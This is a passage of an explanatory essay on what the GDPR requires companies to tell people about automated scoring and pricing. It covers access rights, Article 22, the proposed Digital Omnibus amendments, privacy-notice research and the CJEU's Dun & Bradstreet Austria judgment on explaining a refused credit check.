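# Explaining automated scores and quotes to the people they affect under the GDPR

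## What the GDPR requires when software scores or prices a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It requires a company that lets software make significant decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them, to give those people meaningful information about how it reaches the decisions.

Suppose a home insurer sells cover through a phone app, which uses a customer's activity, shopping and location and shows her a quote. She is free to ask how the insurer arrived at the price. The answer she should get depends on several articles of the GDPR, which apply at different moments. Some apply only if the quote counts as a particular kind of decision, so the exact meaning of the terms matters more than usual.

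When an insurer's app scores or prices a person, she is the data subject, the person the personal data relate to. The insurer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for that processing. A firm that only hosts the app on the insurer's instructions is a processor, and her questions go to the insurer. A data broker that sells the insurer a ready-made score is usually a controller in its own right, so she can put questions to the broker too.

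Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 4's examples include work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour and movements. An app that uses a phone's location to work out how often the owner's flat is empty is profiling the owner, regardless of how the insurer uses the result. A solely automated decision is one that has legal or similarly significant effects and is made without meaningful human involvement. Either can occur without the other. If an underwriter reads a score and makes up her own mind, there is profiling but no solely automated decision. A fine triggered by a speed camera is a solely automated decision that involves no profiling.

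The GDPR's strongest duties to explain apply to solely automated decisions. A company that doesn't want to explain therefore has a reason to argue that it made no such decision. Whether an insurance quote counts as one is disputed.

### Who owes what, and when

Three provisions, in almost the same words, require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling. "At least in those cases", the controller must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved, along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. The provisions differ in when the controller must provide this information and whether the person has to ask for it first. Article 22 gives the person rights that this information can help them exercise.

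| Provision | When it applies | Who starts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the company collects data from the person | The company |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the company gets the data elsewhere: within a reasonable period, a month at most, and sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on | The company |
| Article 15(1)(h) | After a request: within a month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests | The person |
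| Article 22(3) | After a solely automated decision that rests on a contract or on explicit consent | The person |

Article 13 applies if the insurer reads location from the customer's own phone, and Article 14 applies if it buys her shopping history from a loyalty scheme. Either way, she should receive an advance notice, which is bound to be general because there is no quote to explain yet. People usually make an access request under Article 15 later, when they already have a result and want to know about it. The customer can make one without waiting for the company to offer anything, and the first copy of her data is free.

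Scholars disagreed about what the near-identical wording implies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), argued that the same words must mean the same thing in all three places. They reasoned that a notice given when data is collected can only describe how a system works in general, so an access request could yield no more than that. Selbst and Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the key word is "meaningful". They argued that the information has to be useful to the person who receives it, especially for exercising their other rights, and that a general description often won't meet that standard.

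Recital 71 of the GDPR lists safeguards for solely automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no obligations by themselves. The matching list in Article 22(3) omits the right to an explanation. The better reading is that Article 22(3) requires an explanation anyway, because it gives people a right to contest the decision, and nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. A sceptic can reply that the legislators left the item out on purpose. The EU's Court of Justice took a line similar to the first reading in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), when it interpreted the phrase "logic involved" as covering how the company had actually used a particular person's data.

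The phrase "at least in those cases" also leaves open what a company owes someone whom it profiles without making a solely automated decision. The articles set no clear minimum, but recital 60 calls for telling people that profiling is taking place and what follows from it, and the general principles of fairness and transparency apply to all processing. An insurer that successfully argues that its quote is not a "decision" must therefore still tell people something about the profiling.

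Trade secrets are the usual reason given for withholding information. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

### Logic, significance and envisaged consequences

Companies tend to run these together in one paragraph of a privacy policy, though a customer needs each for a different purpose.

The logic involved is how the data lead to the result. An insurer could write, "Your premium depends on your postcode, your past claims and how many hours a week your home stands empty, and the empty hours raised it most." An advance notice could list these three factors but not which one raised the premium most, because that is specific to one customer's quote.

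Significance is how much depends on the processing for the person. A lender could write: "Your score alone decides whether you get this loan, and no employee looks at your application before we refuse it." An applicant who reads that knows the score is worth checking. A score that a loan officer glances at among ten other documents has a different significance, even if the formula is the same.

Envisaged consequences are what may happen next. The insurer might write, "If your home stands empty for longer next year, your premium may rise at renewal, and we may decline to renew." This is the part that lets a person change her behaviour or take her business elsewhere.

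A sentence such as "we use automated systems to offer you the best price" discloses that automation exists, which is a separate item on the list, but it supplies none of the three.

Article 12 also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. A page of model coefficients would fail that test with most customers, even if it were complete. So would a readable paragraph that the insurer put nine screens deep in an app.

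### Article 22 and its three exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The data protection authorities read this as a prohibition that binds the company whether or not anyone objects, although the wording suggests a right that a person has to invoke. The choice of reading makes a large practical difference because most people never object. It can also be hard to tell a score from a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

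Article 22(2) allows such decisions on three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. An online insurer would reach for this one first.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable protections. Detection of fraud and tax evasion is the example in recital 71.
- The person has given explicit consent. Tapping "accept" on a bundle of terms is unlikely to be enough, because consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given.

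If an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, that statute must provide the safeguards.

Article 22(4) prohibits solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest permits it. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. This is a concern for insurers that use activity data, because step counts and sleep times can reveal an illness. An insurer can therefore end up processing health data without having asked a health question.

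### What the regulators asked for in 2018

The *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* are still the fullest official guidance on these requirements. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the national data protection authorities, revised them in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. They don't bind courts, but they show what an investigator is likely to look for.

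The regulators said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the system produces. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. The same standard applies when a person demands human intervention after a decision, and the reviewer should then also consider any new information that person provides.

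The regulators consider an effect "similarly significant" if it seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it lasts, or if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples are access to credit, jobs, health services and education. They accepted that a price can be significant if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a good or service, but it is unclear whether an ordinary price difference counts, such as a premium forty euros higher than a neighbour's.

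To rely on the contract ground, the controller has to show that this type of automated processing is necessary, not just convenient. It isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal.

The regulators wanted companies to find simple ways to explain the reasoning behind a decision or the criteria used, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm, and they did not accept complexity as an excuse. In their example, a lender that rejects applicants by score should set out the main characteristics it considered, where each piece of information came from and why it is relevant. This information comes from the application form, the conduct of earlier accounts, including arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. The lender should also confirm that it tests its scoring methods regularly, and name a contact for anyone who wants it to reconsider a refusal.

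Their example of explaining consequences is a motor insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how customers drive. The insurer offers an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates hard and brakes late, and shows how such habits affect the premium. This is a good idea that a home insurer could easily copy, but it doesn't explain the customer's own quote.

That limitation was deliberate. The authorities wrote that, for access requests, Article 15(1)(h) concerns the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". They expected the controller to name the factors and their weight at an aggregate level. Companies had good reason to rely on this passage in 2018, but it has been the weakest part of the document since *Dun & Bradstreet*.

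### Accounting to a regulator and accounting to a person

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the GDPR's basic principles, such as lawfulness, fairness, transparency and accuracy, and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. To do this, companies keep records of their processing under Article 30. They must show these records to the supervisory authority on request. They also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before starting systematic and extensive profiling on which they base significant decisions, and they test models for errors and record the results.

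None of that goes to the customer. An insurer can have a flawless impact assessment and still be unable to explain one customer's quote if nobody designed the system to keep the inputs and model version behind each quote. A clear and correct explanation of one quote also doesn't show that the insurer has a legal basis for collecting location data. A regulator can investigate the whole system over months and compel the insurer to produce documents, while a customer asking about a single price has little to rely on beyond the insurer's one-month deadline to respond.

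If someone complains about a quote and the insurer says it explained the quote properly, Article 5(2) requires the insurer to show that it did. The insurer can only do that from records it has kept.

### When a company may refuse to answer

Article 12(5) lets a controller refuse an access request, or charge a reasonable fee for answering it, when the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. The controller has to prove that the request meets this standard. For years it was unclear whether a person's first request could be excessive.

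In March 2026, the Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler* (case C-526/24) that even a person's first access request can be excessive if the controller demonstrates an abusive intention. This means that the person made the request to create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. In that case, a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of an optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and sent an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, pointing to online reports that he did this to one company after another in order to claim damages. He then demanded at least €1,000. The Court held that a public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence of abuse, together with the other circumstances. A person whose request is wrongly refused can still get compensation if they prove actual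 damage and their own conduct was not its decisive cause.

*Brillen Rottler* applies to requests whose sender hopes for a refusal. A customer with a genuine question about a real quote is in a very different position. She may well have another motive, such as haggling, switching insurer or suing, but that does not bar her request. In its 2023 judgment in *FT v DW*, the Court held that a dental patient who wanted his records for a possible malpractice claim did not have to give reasons.

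### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would keep the wording of Article 15(1)(h), including "meaningful information about the logic involved", but would change who can be refused an answer, who gets advance notice, and when a company may automate decisions.

The Commission proposed amending Article 12(5) to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, where the person "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed lightening the burden of proof, so that controllers would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. The proposal goes well beyond *Brillen Rottler*. Read literally, it would cover customers who haggle and patients who sue, as well as serial claimants. This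 matters particularly to workers, who often request their data for disputes over pay or dismissal. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported in November on a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

The Commission proposed a new exemption from the advance notices required by Article 13. It would apply when a person has a "clear and circumscribed relationship" with a controller whose activity is not data-intensive, such as a craftsman, and there are reasonable grounds to assume that the person already knows who the controller is and why it wants the data. The exemption would not apply if the controller makes solely automated decisions, passes the data to others or does anything likely to create a high risk. An insurer with a location-tracking app would probably not qualify, even if a court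 ruled that its quotes were not decisions, because its activity is clearly data-intensive.

The Commission's proposed amendment to Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only on one of the three existing grounds. This would help the customer by ending the debate about whether she has to invoke the right. But the contract ground would then apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", which would severely weaken the necessity test of 2018. An insurer could rely on that ground even if a human underwriter could make the decision. It would still owe an explanation, because the decision would still be solely automated, so the likely result is more automated decisions, each with the same duty to explain.

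The data protection authorities responded on 10 February 2026, in a joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They objected to using a person's purpose to decide whether an access request is abusive. Their sharpest criticism was of another amendment, which would change the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". This would affect explanations because, under the Commission's definition, information is not personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. If an analytics firm held the customer's movements under a code number and could not work out who she was, she would have nothing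 to request from that firm under the GDPR.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had doubts of their own. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, noted in March that an early Council text appeared to drop both the new definition and the restructuring of Article 22. By 21 May the presidency had circulated a further compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), with detailed wording on all three articles:

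- On Article 12(5), the drafters replaced the test of purpose with one of "abusive intention", which the controller must demonstrate. Their examples include an offer to withdraw the request in return for some benefit, and an infringement that the person deliberately provoked in order to claim compensation, which is *Brillen Rottler* almost to the letter. Another example is vaguer and more worrying: a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A defendant company could try that against nearly anyone who requests data during a lawsuit.
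- On Article 13, they narrowed the exemption further, ruling out complex processing, large amounts of data and special categories, and added small sports clubs and associations as typical beneficiaries. They also spelled out that a company which may skip the notice must still answer an access request.
- On Article 22, they restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. A recital nonetheless preserves the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision a human could have taken. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive, which is a much smaller demand than comparing automation with a person.

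Negotiators had five months to alter the May draft before the Council settled its formal negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. That mandate, document ST 14756/26, is the text to check for the member states' final wording on Articles 12, 13 and 22. White's account of the mandate does not mention those articles, but it confirms that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. The analytics firm in the example would therefore not get its exemption through a change to that definition. Most of the public quarrel has been about a clause easing the use of personal data for AI, which Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, called "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

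The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the file, published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that it largely preserves the safeguards on data subjects' rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members then tabled many amendments. For its *Ranking*, published in October, noyb reviewed more than 1,000 of them on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Parliament, Council and Commission can begin negotiating the final text only after that. Until they finish, companies must answer access requests under the current GDPR.

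## Why a consent notice cannot explain a particular result

Most people first learn about automated decisions from a paragraph in a privacy policy, which they have to accept before an app will run. That paragraph will do little to help a customer understand a surprising quote she receives later, even if it is accurate and she reads every word. Companies still often treat her acceptance as if no further explanation were needed.

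### One insurer's notice

Lemonade sells household and liability insurance through a website and an app. In the section on automated decisions in its privacy notice for Dutch customers, *Commitment For Protecting Your Privacy* (2024), Lemonade says that software evaluates an applicant's answers "to calculate your individual risk profile". The profile determines whether Lemonade will insure her, up to what limits and at what premium. The software uses her answers "in addition to other factors". Elsewhere in the notice, Lemonade says that outside firms may help it calculate a risk score for the property from the structure of the house and the probability of damage from flood, heavy rain, storm, landslide, hail or wildfire.

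This is a good deal better than a bare statement that software sets the price. An applicant can see that a lot depends on the profile, and Lemonade tells her that she may be able to have a human recalculate the result. Suppose, though, that her quote is far higher than she expected. She still could not learn from the notice:

- what the "other factors" are
- what risk score her home received, which firm supplied it, and whether flood or storm accounts for most of it
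- whether the data Lemonade holds about her and her home are correct
- which factor raised her premium, and by how much
- what she could change to get a lower quote

Some of these gaps come from poor drafting. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, lists the regulators' recommendations for good practice. These include explaining which categories of data are used, how the company builds any profile, and why that profile is relevant to the decision. Lemonade could put all of this in a notice, but its section on automated decisions covers only the categories of data, and only partly.

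Lemonade's *Privacy Policy* (2022) for French customers lists household members, marital status and date of birth among the data the company requests for a quote, where the Dutch version has "further details about you". But even the French applicant cannot tell from that list whether being married raises or lowers her premium.

### What better drafting cannot supply

The first obstacle is that a company writes its notice before it has the data behind a particular result. Lemonade last updated its Dutch notice in May 2024. Someone who applies two years later wants to know about the answers she typed that day and about a property score that an outside firm may have recalculated the previous winter.

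Timing matters even more when an app keeps collecting data after the customer accepts the notice. In *Trustworthy Transparency by Design*, Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2021) object that advance consent requires people to understand the effects of giving access to their data, even though companies may later use it in unexpected ways. A customer who lets her insurer's app read her location in January is unlikely to foresee that the insurer will count her month in hospital in June as a month when her home was empty.

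Every applicant also receives the same notice, so it cannot explain why one neighbour got a higher quote than another.

The one exception, in principle, is an insurer that publishes its entire tariff, because a customer who knew every value the insurer had entered for her could then work out the price herself. Even with the full tariff, a Lemonade customer could not do this from the notice, because she would also need her property score, which the notice mentions but cannot give her.

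The last difficulty is that consent does not remove the duty to explain. Lemonade ends its section on automated decisions by declaring that, by applying for insurance, "you consent to Lemonade's use of those methods". This is unlikely to be valid consent under Article 22(2)(c), which has to be explicit, because Lemonade infers it from the act of applying. Even valid consent would only let the company leave the decision to software. The company would still owe the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and *EU AI Act and GDPR* (Cooper, 2025) notes that this duty extends to its response to an access request.

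Often consent does not even have that effect. Lemonade gives contract and legitimate interest as its legal bases for processing the data behind a quote. It also needs a separate exception under Article 22 to let software decide alone, and an online insurer may well rely on contract there too. If it does, the customer's "I agree" has no legal effect on the automated decision, and she cannot stop the decision by withdrawing her agreement.

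She can still ask for a person to review the result, but her request will be much more effective if she knows what to dispute, such as a flood score that is actually for a different street.

### Whether people read and understand notices

All of this assumes that the customer reads the notice, and researchers have long known that few people do. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. The number of sites was a rough extrapolation from monthly figures, but even if the true total were many times smaller, it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to read every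 policy.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. The terms of service said that NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency and take the user's first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses. Joining a social network may not seem a weighty decision, and people might take more care over insurance, but they would need to take much more care to notice clauses like these.

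*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better design helps. In the experiment, 293 parents imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent was randomly assigned one of six versions of the same privacy policy and had to scroll to the end before continuing. The parents then answered six questions about the policy from memory, and five correct answers counted as a pass.

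| Version of the policy | Median time on the policy | Passed first time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlighted, in six sections, at least 5 seconds on each | 55 seconds | 30.6% |
| Plain text, then illustrated slides, at least 5 seconds on each | 70 seconds | 41.7% |

Each of these groups had fewer than 50 parents, and neither improvement over plain text was statistically reliable, even though the slides appeared clearly better. Parents given a version with highlighting, sections and explanations in simple language did slightly worse on their first attempt than those given plain text. In three of the groups, parents who failed could review the material and try again. Two-thirds of them improved, but even in the slides group, only 26 of 48 parents had passed after both attempts.

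The parents' confidence and willingness to consent had little to do with what they understood. In the plain-text group, 81.5% felt that they understood the terms, nearly five times the share who passed the quiz. Where parents could consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who failed consented, compared with 96.9% of those who passed. Ma and colleagues had to exclude about three-quarters of the people who started, most of whom dropped out near the beginning. Answering a quiz from memory is also harder than real life, where parents can look things up. Even so, these results make it very hard to treat a tap on "accept" as evidence of understanding, as Lemonade's clause does by having applicants acknowledge that they "understand" its use of automated decisions.

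Changing the layout has not reliably solved the problem either. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read policies laid out as continuous text, collapsible sections, or collapsible sections with short previews. The layout changed where people looked and how they moved through the text but did not uniformly improve comprehension, which was closely linked to sustained attention.

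The researchers in these experiments tested people on the contents of a policy, so even a perfect score would not help someone understand a surprising result. A parent who answered all six questions correctly would know what data the app may collect, but not what it had inferred about her child.

### How often companies disclose automated decisions

The available audits mostly check whether a privacy policy contains a required item. For *Automated Detection of GDPR Disclosure Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Al Rahat, Le and Tian (2021) collected 9,761 policies from the most popular websites in the UK in October 2018, five months after the GDPR began to apply. They built a classifier from 1,080 policies that trained annotators had labeled, then applied it to the whole set. Only 15.3% of the sites disclosed anything about profiling or automated decisions.

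That figure is old and easy to overinterpret. The researchers expected every company to address the subject, even if only to deny making such decisions, so the 84.7% that didn't address it would include a cake shop that never profiled anyone. To find out how many companies fail to disclose automated decisions, an auditor would first have to know which companies make them, and can't learn that from policies that don't mention them.

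Counting has since become easier. Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), in *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, gathered 703,791 privacy policies of Android apps and built a tool that uses language models to mark the phrases that meet each of 21 disclosure requirements, including the one on automated decisions. To check the tool, they had two people review each of 200 policies, which took each reviewer about 15 minutes per policy. Reviewing the whole collection this way would take some 350,000 hours. The best of the eight models they tested scored 0.73 out of 1 at identifying which requirements a passage addressed, and newer models should do better.

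Even a flawless tool of this kind would be easy for a company to satisfy. It would correctly record that Lemonade discloses automated decisions, but the applicant would still have all of her questions. To measure how specific a notice is, an audit would need to check whether the company names its factors, describes how it combines them and states the possible consequences for the customer.

Other audits suggest that even the general descriptions may be incomplete. *PrivPRISM* (2026) examined 3,400 app policies and found little information about users' control over their data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy regulation, reports that 35% of European websites collect data that their policies do not disclose. If an insurer's notice leaves out a source of data, a customer who reads the notice to understand her quote may look for the cause in the wrong place.

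### What notices are good for

Notices are still worth keeping, because an explanation after the fact comes too late for someone who would never have handed over her data. An applicant who objects to outside firms scoring her home can learn from Lemonade's notice that this may happen and buy insurance elsewhere. McDonald and Cranor compare privacy policies to nutrition labels, which let shoppers learn things about a food before buying it that they could not judge even after eating it. Some critics of advance permission would keep it for the most sensitive data. Zieglmeier and Pretschner want companies to show people every use of their data, but accept that health and genetic data will always need preventive protection.

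A notice is also a public commitment. The GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and restricts other uses, so a regulator can hold a company to the purposes it has stated. In the United States, companies generally did not have to publish a policy, but the Federal Trade Commission could enforce any policy they did publish. It even acted against Cartmanager, a shopping-cart software provider with no policy of its own, for secretly renting out customer lists when the shops using its software had promised not to sell customers' data. Regulators and researchers need written promises to catch companies breaking them, and the finding that 35% of sites collect undisclosed data depends on comparing policies with practice.

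Better formats can fix some of the faults. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, describes layered notices, which put a short standardised form in front of the full policy so that a customer can find the main points in a minute. A just-in-time notice appears when the app asks for the data. When an insurer's app first asks for location, it could display: "We use this to estimate how often your home is empty, which can raise your premium." The sentence is far more useful there than on page nine of a policy, because the customer can still refuse.

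Just-in-time notices are difficult to show on many connected devices because, as Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) observe in *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, many of them have no screen. They add that users who read the standard terms still cannot renegotiate them. They see new ways of interacting with devices as an opportunity to let people adjust their consent over time instead of giving it once.

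A customer who reads a short, well-timed notice and adjusts her settings carefully still doesn't know which values the insurer used for her quote, whether they were right or how they affected the price. Her consent also has no more legal effect than tapping "accept" on a long policy would.

An insurer could also show her those values beside the quote and explain how each one affected the premium. That would answer most of her questions, but it would no longer be an advance notice. The insurer would have to produce it separately for each customer, using the data and model version behind that quote.

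## Dun & Bradstreet: the refused phone contract

The leading case on how much a company must explain in response to an access request began with a refused phone contract for €10 a month.

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a customer's contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Bisnode Austria, a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, identified in the court papers only as CK, wanted to know why. She won a final court decision in 2019 but still had no proper answer more than five years later, when her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU's main judgment on explaining automated decisions.

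### A final decision that nobody enforced

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had disclosed little more than a score showing that CK had very good credit standing and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

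This made the refusal harder to understand, because someone with very good credit standing should be able to get a €10 contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later took up the case, thought the agency's information was very likely false.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK on 23 October 2019 and gave the agency two weeks to provide meaningful information or adequate reasons why it could not. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK then applied to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling. In January 2020 the city turned her down because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

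The Vienna court pointed out that the city had no power to decide this, because an enforcing authority has to carry out a court's decision even if it would have decided differently. Under Austrian law, the Vienna court had to issue the enforcement order itself and set a penalty for each day the agency failed to comply. The order also had to state exactly what the agency must do. The 2019 ruling had left that open, so the court appointed a university professor as an expert to work it out.

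### What the expert asked for

The expert concluded that CK needed at least four things to understand her score:

- the data about her that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

Suppose one of the intervals covers ages 25 to 34, and the agency gives everyone in it the same value for age. CK would learn which interval she was in. Because the expert also wanted the neighbouring intervals, she would learn at what age her value would go up or down.

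The expert added a two-part test. When CK's values were entered, the formula had to produce the score the agency had actually given her, and that score had to make the refusal plausible. The "very good" score she had received would have failed the second part.

An agency could still invent a formula that happened to fit one person. To prevent this, the expert wanted a list of every score the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, with at least 100 people on it. The agency would have to document all of these scores, or at least 25 chosen by the court, in the same detail as hers. If the results cast doubt on the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's systems.

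This would be a very effective check, but it is a lot of work just to explain one refused phone contract, and it would show CK other people's credit data. The Vienna court recognised the privacy problem and also had to deal with the agency's claim to trade secrecy. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The CJEU took three years to answer, partly because it suspended the case for over a year while it decided *SCHUFA*, which concerned when a credit score is itself a decision. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) stayed at least one other scoring complaint until the CJEU had ruled in CK's case.

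### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require "useful" information and the Romanian version "relevant" information, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't pick the least demanding one.

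The Court also read "logic" broadly. The Czech version of the GDPR uses a word for "procedure" here, and the Polish version uses a word for "principles". The Court combined both meanings and held that the provision covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to obtain a specific result. Article 12 also requires the company to present this information concisely and intelligibly.

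The Court relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). A person can't properly use her rights under Article 22(3) without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK could hardly contest the refusal when the only score she had seen was a good one. The Court therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

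The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. This is the most important phrase in the judgment, because it rules out the answer that CK received. If Dun & Bradstreet made one profile for the operator and described another to her, she is entitled to see the real one, and the company must explain how it reached that result and why the two results differ.

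A credit agency also fails to meet its duty if it sends a customer forty pages of documentation and leaves her to find the reason in it. The Court held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

A company may still use a formula in its explanation. The expert had asked for a simple one, and if a score is a weighted sum of five factors, the sum with a sentence about each factor may well be the clearest explanation. The Court held that a model's complexity does not relieve the company of the duty to explain, and that the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used. A lender whose staff cannot explain a model should therefore solve that problem before using the model on applicants.

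The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An agency might write, "If you had no open debt-collection claim, your score would have been high enough for this contract." This explanation is short and doesn't reveal the formula, and the applicant can see from it what to dispute if the claim is not hers.

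But the Court only said that the Vienna court *could* accept this, and it did not say which changes the company should describe. "You would have passed if you were ten years older" might be accurate, but it would not help CK. Choosing and computing such statements is a separate technical problem. They are also useless if the company computes them for the wrong score, so Dun & Bradstreet would still need to disclose the real score first.

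### The end of the right-to-explanation dispute

The judgment largely settles scholars' argument, ongoing since 2017, about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The Court agreed with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that Article 15 belongs together with the provisions on advance notices, but it still found a right to an explanation of the result.

The judgment supports Selbst and Powles much more strongly, because the Court essentially adopted their test of whether the information helps people exercise their rights. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, cited them for this test. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule.

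Malgieri and Comandé had taken a third position in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They used "legibility" to mean that people can see how a company uses their data and understand what they see. A company that published its source code would be transparent, but its decisions would not be legible to most customers. Richard de la Tour drew on their paper for the double meaning of "meaningful", which the Court then adopted. The rejection of bare formulas also fits their view well.

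The Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15 and used recital 71 only to interpret that article. A person therefore usually has to ask for an explanation.

The judgment also largely undermines the view in the regulators' 2018 guidelines that an access request does not entitle a person to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court quoted the guidelines' advice on simple language with approval but did not mention that passage.

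Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which Richard de la Tour also cited, may have held up best. They doubted that a right to explanation was the remedy people needed, partly because most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights. According to the Court, CK had the right all along, but it helped her very little.

### Trade secrets go to the authority or the court

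Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy throughout, and Austrian law supported its position. Under section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, people generally had no right of access if access would endanger a trade secret of the company or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

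A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must now give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The Court took this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a case about using personal data as evidence in civil litigation. In such cases, a judge can look at the data first and pass on all or part of it to the other side if that side needs it for a fair hearing.

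This is a significant loss for companies, which could previously claim secrecy and wait for the customer to give up. Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts because he thought companies don't have to disclose their algorithms. That seems optimistic, since he also thought people should learn how a company weighted its criteria, and a credit agency is likely to regard the weights as the most valuable part of its algorithm.

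The Court did not say whether the company must hand over the material as soon as it withholds something from a customer, or only once she has complained. The timing matters a great deal, because most customers who receive a letter citing trade secrets will never complain.

The ruling also left CK's position uncertain. The Vienna court had asked what she must receive, as a minimum, if the judges see more than she does. It worried that she might have to contest a decision without the details she needed. The CJEU answered only that the authority or court must strike a balance.

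### What the person still cannot check

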